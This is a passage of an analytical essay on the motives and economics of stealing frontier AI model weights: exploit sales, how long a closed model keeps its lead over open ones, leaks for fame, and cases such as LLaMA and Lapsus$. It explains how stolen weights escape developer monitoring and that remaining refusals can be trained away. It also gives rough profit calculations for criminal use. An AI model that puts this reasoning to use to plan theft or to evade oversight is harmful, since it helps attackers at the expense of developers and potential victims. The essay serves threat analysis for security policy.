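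Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Anthropic restricted the model largely because it could turn software flaws into working pieces of an attack and combine them into a complete one (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). Epoch AI stresses in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. An attacker needs both, so a model that has both can replace more of his work. AISI found that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security, and many of the companies that gangs rob have such systems.

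The second example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classed in September 2026 as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of approved testers can use the model's full abilities. A criminal with an ordinary Astra account therefore lacks the hacking abilities he would most want.

Stolen weights would give a criminal the model's abilities without much of the developer's restriction. Evaluators can test the leading closed models with their safeguards off, so the abilities are in the model itself and the developer adds much of the restriction around it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists the controls that stop working once people can run a published model themselves, including access controls, rate limits, and monitoring. These controls also stop working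 when the weights are stolen, and the thief can train away any refusals that remain.

A professional gang may worry more about monitoring than about bans. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could discover attempts to use Claude for biological weapons, ban the accounts and report them because the models run on a system it oversees. A gang that plans a large theft through a Claude account leaves a record of its targets and methods with a company that talks to the police, and opening a new account doesn't erase that record. If the gang ran stolen weights itself, the company would have no such record.

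The gang could also profit without attacking anyone itself. It could rent chips for a week, have the model look for unknown flaws in popular software, and sell the exploits to a broker such as Operation Zero. One sale at $500,000, the value of Peter Williams' last contract, would pay for eight chips for almost two years at $4 an hour each. The broker would never need to learn about the stolen model, and the developer would have no product to test for a fingerprint. On this view, the gang can use the model to make goods that already have buyers, and it avoids nearly all the problems of selling the weights.

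This is the best reason to expect that a capable criminal group might want weights for itself, but the argument has weaknesses. Williams sold tools that professionals at a defence contractor had built, and the broker paid only after testing them, so a gang would need people who could check and finish the model's work. A gang may also be able to get access to a restricted model without stealing its weights, as the unauthorised users of Mythos Preview did. Most importantly, the argument depends on the stolen model staying well ahead of the models anyone can download.

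### How long the lead would last

Part of Mythos Preview's lead over open models lasted about four months. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's own comparison of the two on ExploitBench, a test built from flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance.

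Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing a free competitor as dangerous, but other evidence also suggests that it is. Epoch AI found that, for six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Anthropic's researchers had the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash build an exploit from two known flaws, which took eight hours, cost $20.40 and needed 20 minutes of a person's attention. The programmer jyn concludes in *A year to fix security* that almost anyone with some savings could keep that model working day and night.

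The gap can also close suddenly. July's best open model, Kimi K3, scored 32 percent on ExploitBench in a joint British and American evaluation, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to CAISI figures reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so these scores aren't comparable with the count of complete exploits. GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained it to find flaws, and that its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended.

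Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models were making the restrictions pointless. By August, this was nearly true on ExploitBench. But Epoch's broader cyber index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, at about their level in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 may also perform better on tests than it would in use. Irregular examined successful runs from one test of finding flaws in open-source code, and about 80 percent of them drew on code the model had memorised, which wouldn't help much with a company's private software. Irregular saw the same pattern in closed models.

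If the lag of six to seven months holds, an open model should match Mythos Preview in every area by about October or November 2026, and Astra by March or April 2027. These dates are rough guesses. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. American limits on chips and distillation could slow the Chinese developers who publish the best open models. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a time because of the cyber risk. If developers like Z.ai stop publishing their most dangerous models, a stolen model could keep its lead over open ones for years.

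Defenders also use the restricted models. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after it gained access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A thief who stole the model in May would have found many of the easiest flaws in Firefox already fixed. The thief would have done better against software whose makers had no access to the model or whose users rarely install updates. But open models can also exploit old flaws in neglected software, so the stolen model would add less there.

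### What a gang would earn by using the model itself

Let B be the extra income per week that the stolen model brings compared with the best alternative, K the extra weekly cost of running it, and n the number of weeks before an open model catches up. The copy is then worth

n(B − K).

The invented gang from earlier makes an average of $7,000 a week from ordinary extortion and gets the files 60 percent of the time. If the stolen model made every break-in succeed, the average would rise to $15,400, so B would be $8,400. The gain is limited because better hacking doesn't make victims more willing to pay, and most refuse.

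With rented chips at $5,400 a week and a lead of 26 weeks, the copy is worth $78,000. In the example, a gang that finds the weights by accident has a 50 percent chance of getting them out and faces $60,000 in costs and risk of arrest. It would lose $21,000 on average by taking them for its own use. If it can run the model on a hijacked server for free, the copy is worth about $218,000 and the gang gains $49,000 on average, roughly what it could expect from demanding a $1 million ransom for the same weights. It could also do both if it was willing to alert the developer.

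A planned theft is much harder to justify. With a 2 percent chance of success, the gang in the example would need the model to be worth $16 million to do as well as ten weeks of ordinary extortion. Over 26 weeks, that is about $615,000 a week, nearly 90 times the gang's usual weekly profit. ShinyHunters, which the FBI says extorted more than $70 million in 2026 by October, would need to increase its takings by only about a third. A gang that sold an exploit for $500,000 every week would also come close, but nobody is known to have sold exploits at that rate. A broker might also become suspicious of an unknown seller with so many good exploits.

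## Stealing weights for notoriety or to leak them

A thief who means to give a model away avoids most of the problems of selling it. He doesn't have to find a buyer, negotiate with the developer, disguise the files or rent chips to run them. He only has to hide his identity and post a torrent, a link that lets downloaders pass the file on to each other, so nobody has to pay for a large server.

Three motives need no buyer:

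- Standing. The thief wants other hackers to admire him. He has to prove that he got in, and a few screenshots or part of the file may be enough.
- A cause. He believes that powerful models should be open, or he opposes the developer's politics. To open the model to everyone, he needs the complete file.
- Harm. He wants to hurt or embarrass the company. Publishing the weights would do that, but so might publishing its emails, which are much smaller.

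In the gang's earlier calculation, somebody had to pay. Here that condition disappears. Let F be what the leak is worth to the thief, meaning the most money he would give up for it. His expected return is

pF − C − R.

In the earlier example, a planned theft has a 2 percent chance of success and costs $250,000, including the risk of arrest. It breaks even only if the leak is worth $12.5 million to the thief, and few people value fame that highly. A gang that finds the weights by accident would need the leak to be worth $120,000 to break even, or $134,000 to match the $7,000 from a week of ordinary extortion. An unpaid teenage hacker has lower costs and gives up no other income, but probably has a much smaller chance of getting the files.

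### Two models that did leak

NovelAI sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. In October 2022, days after launching an image generator, it announced that an intruder had broken into its code repositories. People were soon sharing its image model and source code by torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder, and there is no public sign of a demand for money.

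NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, tried to have the copies removed. In one takedown notice, archived by GitHub, it accused a user of linking to the leaked software and copying part of its internal systems, and said it had caught the same user once before. One of the repositories it complained about was a version for graphics cards with little memory. Hobbyists merged the leaked weights into their own image models, which other people merged again, so removing the original files could no longer undo the leak.

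NovelAI stayed in business after the leak and released better models the following year. Its subscribers were paying for convenience as well as the model, and many presumably didn't want to install anything. The case is a reason to doubt that a leak would destroy a developer. But NovelAI had built its image model on a model that was already open, so it had less to lose than a company that had trained a frontier model from scratch.

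Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models, leaked without a break-in. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered it to researchers, government agencies and other organisations that applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later a user called "llamanon" gave the files away in a torrent on 4chan, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023). The user had presumably received them from Meta or from somebody Meta had approved. CyberScoop reports that somebody then asked Meta to add the torrent link to its GitHub page, probably to make fun of the company.

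*Runaway LLaMA* reports that users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta responded with takedown requests. Vice reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights. Boughedda notes that Meta's spokesperson did not deny the leak and said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The model spread anyway. Within days a programmer had written free software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and permitted most commercial uses.

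LLaMA leaked because Meta gave the files to many people, any of whom could pass them on, as in Nevo's example of 50 employees. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Fortune (2026), made a similar point about the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview. He thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 approved companies probably had access. That access was to the running model, not to the weights.

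In January 2024, an old Mistral model appeared online in a leak similar to Meta's. Mistral's chief executive blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. No evidence links any of these leaks to an extortion group.

### What Lapsus$ wanted

Extortion groups sometimes care about more than money. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government's panel for investigating major cyberattacks, examined the original Lapsus$ in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). It found that the group demanded payments "while rarely following up" and sometimes seemed to attack only for attention.

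Lapsus$ said it only wanted profit. The Board also considered notoriety, amusement and ideology plausible motives, and it could not tell whether members had different motives. The evidence for notoriety is that the group announced its attacks to tens of thousands of Telegram followers and let them vote on whom to attack next. The evidence for ideology is weaker. Members criticized Brazil's pandemic health policies in public chats, which may explain why the group broke into the country's health ministry in December 2021. The intruders deleted the ministry's COVID-19 vaccination database, which earned them nothing.

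Experts disagreed about how much money the group made. The FBI told the Board that it didn't know of Lapsus$ selling any stolen data and had found no evidence that any victim had paid a ransom, though it couldn't rule out undisclosed payments. Other experts had seen some victims pay. If the FBI was right, the group kept attacking famous companies for months while earning almost nothing from extortion, which suggests that its members enjoyed the attacks. They may also have been able to afford some unprofitable thefts because they had other income. Mint's *GTA 6 hacker Arion Kurtaj, who breached Rockstar with Amazon Fire Stick* reports that Lapsus$ members used stolen information to take at least $300,000 from cryptocurrency investors.

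Lapsus$ was unusual. Many of the researchers the Board consulted thought the wider set of groups it studied mainly wanted money.

### The Grand Theft Auto VI leak

Arion Kurtaj, a teenager from Oxfordshire, was one of the group's main members. In September 2022 he was on bail for earlier attacks and living in a hotel, where police had moved him for his protection. He broke into Rockstar Games using a phone, the hotel television's internet connection and an Amazon Fire Stick (a small video-streaming device), and took 90 clips of its unfinished game Grand Theft Auto VI.

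He then posted a message in Rockstar's internal chat, threatening to start releasing the game's source code if the company did not contact him on Telegram within 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Arion Kurtaj?*. Rockstar did not reply, and he posted the clips on a gaming forum. His message named no price and gave the company only a day to respond, which suggests he did not badly want a ransom, though he may have planned to name a price once Rockstar answered. The Cyber Safety Review Board also describes hackers who tried to extort an unnamed games company by email. They offered to sell the code of one well-known game for at least $10,000 but said that other stolen games were not for sale. This sounds very much like the Rockstar case, and if it is, he wanted some money but also wanted to keep some of what he stole for himself.

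Kurtaj was apparently acting alone by then, according to The Record's *British court convicts two teen Lapsus$ members of hacking tech firms*, so the Rockstar theft is better evidence about him than about the group. The prosecutor at the 2023 trial saw the same attitude in his accomplices, describing a "juvenile desire to stick two fingers up to those they are attacking", according to WBU's *The 17-year-old Albanian wants 4 million USD after the hacking he did*. Insurance Journal (2023) lists the motives that came out at the trial as notoriety, money and "lolz". Kurtaj and another teenager had earlier demanded $4 million from the telecoms companies BT and EE, which did not pay.

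Rockstar said it spent $5 million and thousands of hours of staff time on recovery. Kurtaj's lawyers replied that the leak had hardly hurt the game, since its first trailer drew 128 million views on YouTube in four days. A leak would hurt an AI model more, because anyone with the hardware could use the model instead of paying for it, whereas nobody could play the game from the leaked footage.

Psychiatrists judged Kurtaj unfit for an ordinary trial, and in December 2023 a judge sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely. An assessment had found that he still intended to return to cybercrime as soon as possible. Doctors later found him fit, and he pleaded guilty in November 2026. He received seven years in prison but was released because of the time he had already spent in hospital and custody, according to Origo's *Hét év börtönt kapott a hacker, aki kiszivárogtatta a GTA 6 felvételeit* (2026).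 The court banned him from Discord and from Telegram, where Lapsus$ had built its audience.

### Young hackers and their audience

For *Pathways into Cyber Crime* (2017), a study of young offenders, Britain's National Crime Agency interviewed people who had committed computer crimes or come close to it. It concluded that money was often not their priority, and that many wanted to complete a challenge and prove themselves to friends on hacking forums. One 18-year-old who had broken into an American government website said he did it to impress the hacking community. The agency could interview only people it had identified, and those who boast are easier to identify, so the study may exaggerate how common this motive is.

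The threat of punishment may also deter teenagers less. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that lighter penalties for juveniles may not deter them from offending again. A young thief may treat R in the formula as close to zero. TimesLIVE (2023) reports that prosecutors told the jury Kurtaj's co-defendant, then 17, had broken into the City of London Police's cloud storage weeks after that force arrested him. But courts do impose long sentences. Thalha Jubair, whom Mint describes as another member of Lapsus$, received five and a half years for his part in a 2024 attack on Transport for London, which the National Crime Agency says caused tens of millions of pounds in losses.

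Teenagers looking for fame could probably reach a developer's ordinary systems. Lapsus$ entered some of the world's best-defended companies without using any previously unknown flaws, mostly by deceiving or bribing staff. But its habits would be poorly suited to stealing weights. The Board describes some of the attacks as "smash-and-grab", with attackers who prioritized speed and missed more valuable data. At least once, attackers announced that they were inside a company before they had finished, and the company cut them off. If an egress limit meant that copying a terabyte took nine days, a thief who boasted on the second day would risk losing access before the copy was complete.

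A thief who mainly wants standing among hackers may not need the whole model, however. A screenshot of a frontier developer's internal systems would impress most of them, and stolen source code would impress them more. Both are much easier to get than the weights.

People with a cause may also prefer to steal something other than weights. A hacker obtained source code from Suno, which makes an AI music generator, and the code reportedly showed how the company had copied millions of songs from the internet, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. Suno said it had identified the break-in in November 2025 and that the code was mostly outdated. Whatever the hacker's motive, someone trying to expose how a developer trained its model would learn far more from code and internal messages than from the weights. Someone who wants AI to be open would need the weights, but can already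 download models that trail the frontier by some months, so they would be risking years in prison to make similar capabilities public some months sooner.

### Fame against profit

Publishing a model ends any chance of an exclusive sale and gives the developer no reason to pay a ransom. It also draws police attention to a theft that might never have been discovered if the thief had sold the weights quietly. Kurtaj posted the Rockstar clips under the username "TeaPotUberHacker" days after breaking into Uber, so his username linked the leak to a second crime.

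An offer to leak the files if nobody buys them, like those TeamPCP made for stolen code, tries to get both rewards. The gang asks for money first and settles for fame if nobody pays. Its expected return becomes

p(qM + (1 − q)F) − C − R.

The table applies this to the gang that finds weights by accident and asks $10 million for them. It assumes that the gang always carries out its threat.

| Chance that somebody pays (q) | Leak worth nothing to the gang | Leak worth $100,000 | Leak worth $500,000 |
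|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $940,000 | $980,000 | $1.14 million |
| 1% | −$10,000 | $39,500 | $237,500 |
| 0% | −$60,000 | −$10,000 | $190,000 |

Fame hardly matters when the gang has a fair chance of a ransom. But if buyers are very scarce, as they seem to be for stolen code, even a modest desire for fame can turn a loss into a gain. The table somewhat overstates the value of leaking, because publishing a frontier model would raise the expected penalty from arrest. A leak can also help the gang later by making its next threat more believable.

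A threat to leak the model makes it harder to sell. A buyer who believes the threat can wait a week and download the model for free, so he will pay only to get it first or to be the only one who has it. The developer has more reason to pay a thief who would enjoy publishing the model, because he is more likely to publish it if he isn't paid. But he is also more likely to publish it after he has been paid, so a developer that thought it was dealing with somebody like Kurtaj would have good reason not to pay.

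### What a public leak would change

Unlike a private sale to one buyer, a leak gives the model to every government, company and gang that wants it, including those that could never have found a seller or afforded the price.

Not everyone who downloaded a leaked frontier model could run it. gHacks' *Brace for impact* says that the day after LLaMA leaked, a user reported loading the smallest version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which an expensive gaming card can provide. A frontier model that takes up a terabyte needs about eight high-memory chips. Few people have those at home, but a small company or a gang can rent them.

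Hobbyists would try to shrink a leaked model. They could cut LLaMA's largest version from about 130 gigabytes to 33 by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. This would save little if the developer already stores the model in 4 bits. But anyone who can run the full model can train a small one on its answers, and many people could run the small one.

As soon as LLaMA leaked, people disagreed about whether such leaks are harmful. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, posted that open-sourcing such models was a terrible idea and that people should expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" (quoted in The Verge, *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, 2023). Meta had argued that researchers with access to LLaMA could help find and fix its flaws, and supporters of open models would extend that argument to everybody.

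The question is still unsettled. AI-written phishing became common, but criminals could also write it with ChatGPT, so its spread is hard to blame on the leak. Researchers built a great deal on LLaMA, but many of them had Meta's permission to use it. LLaMA was also well behind the best closed models of its day, so neither side can learn much from its leak about what would happen if someone leaked a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than anything else available.

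A leak of such a model would probably do more harm than a sale to one criminal group, which can rob only a limited number of companies at once. Supporters of openness could say that a leak at least helps defenders as well as attackers. But defenders who find a flaw have to fix it and then persuade users to install the update, while an attacker can use it the same day. Help with biological weapons would be worse still, since no software update protects against a pathogen. Supporters could also say that everyone knows about a leak, which is a fair point when the alternative is a secret sale to a foreign intelligence service. After such a sale, the developer might not know that its model had been stolen, and nobody would hurry to fix the flaws that the service was finding.
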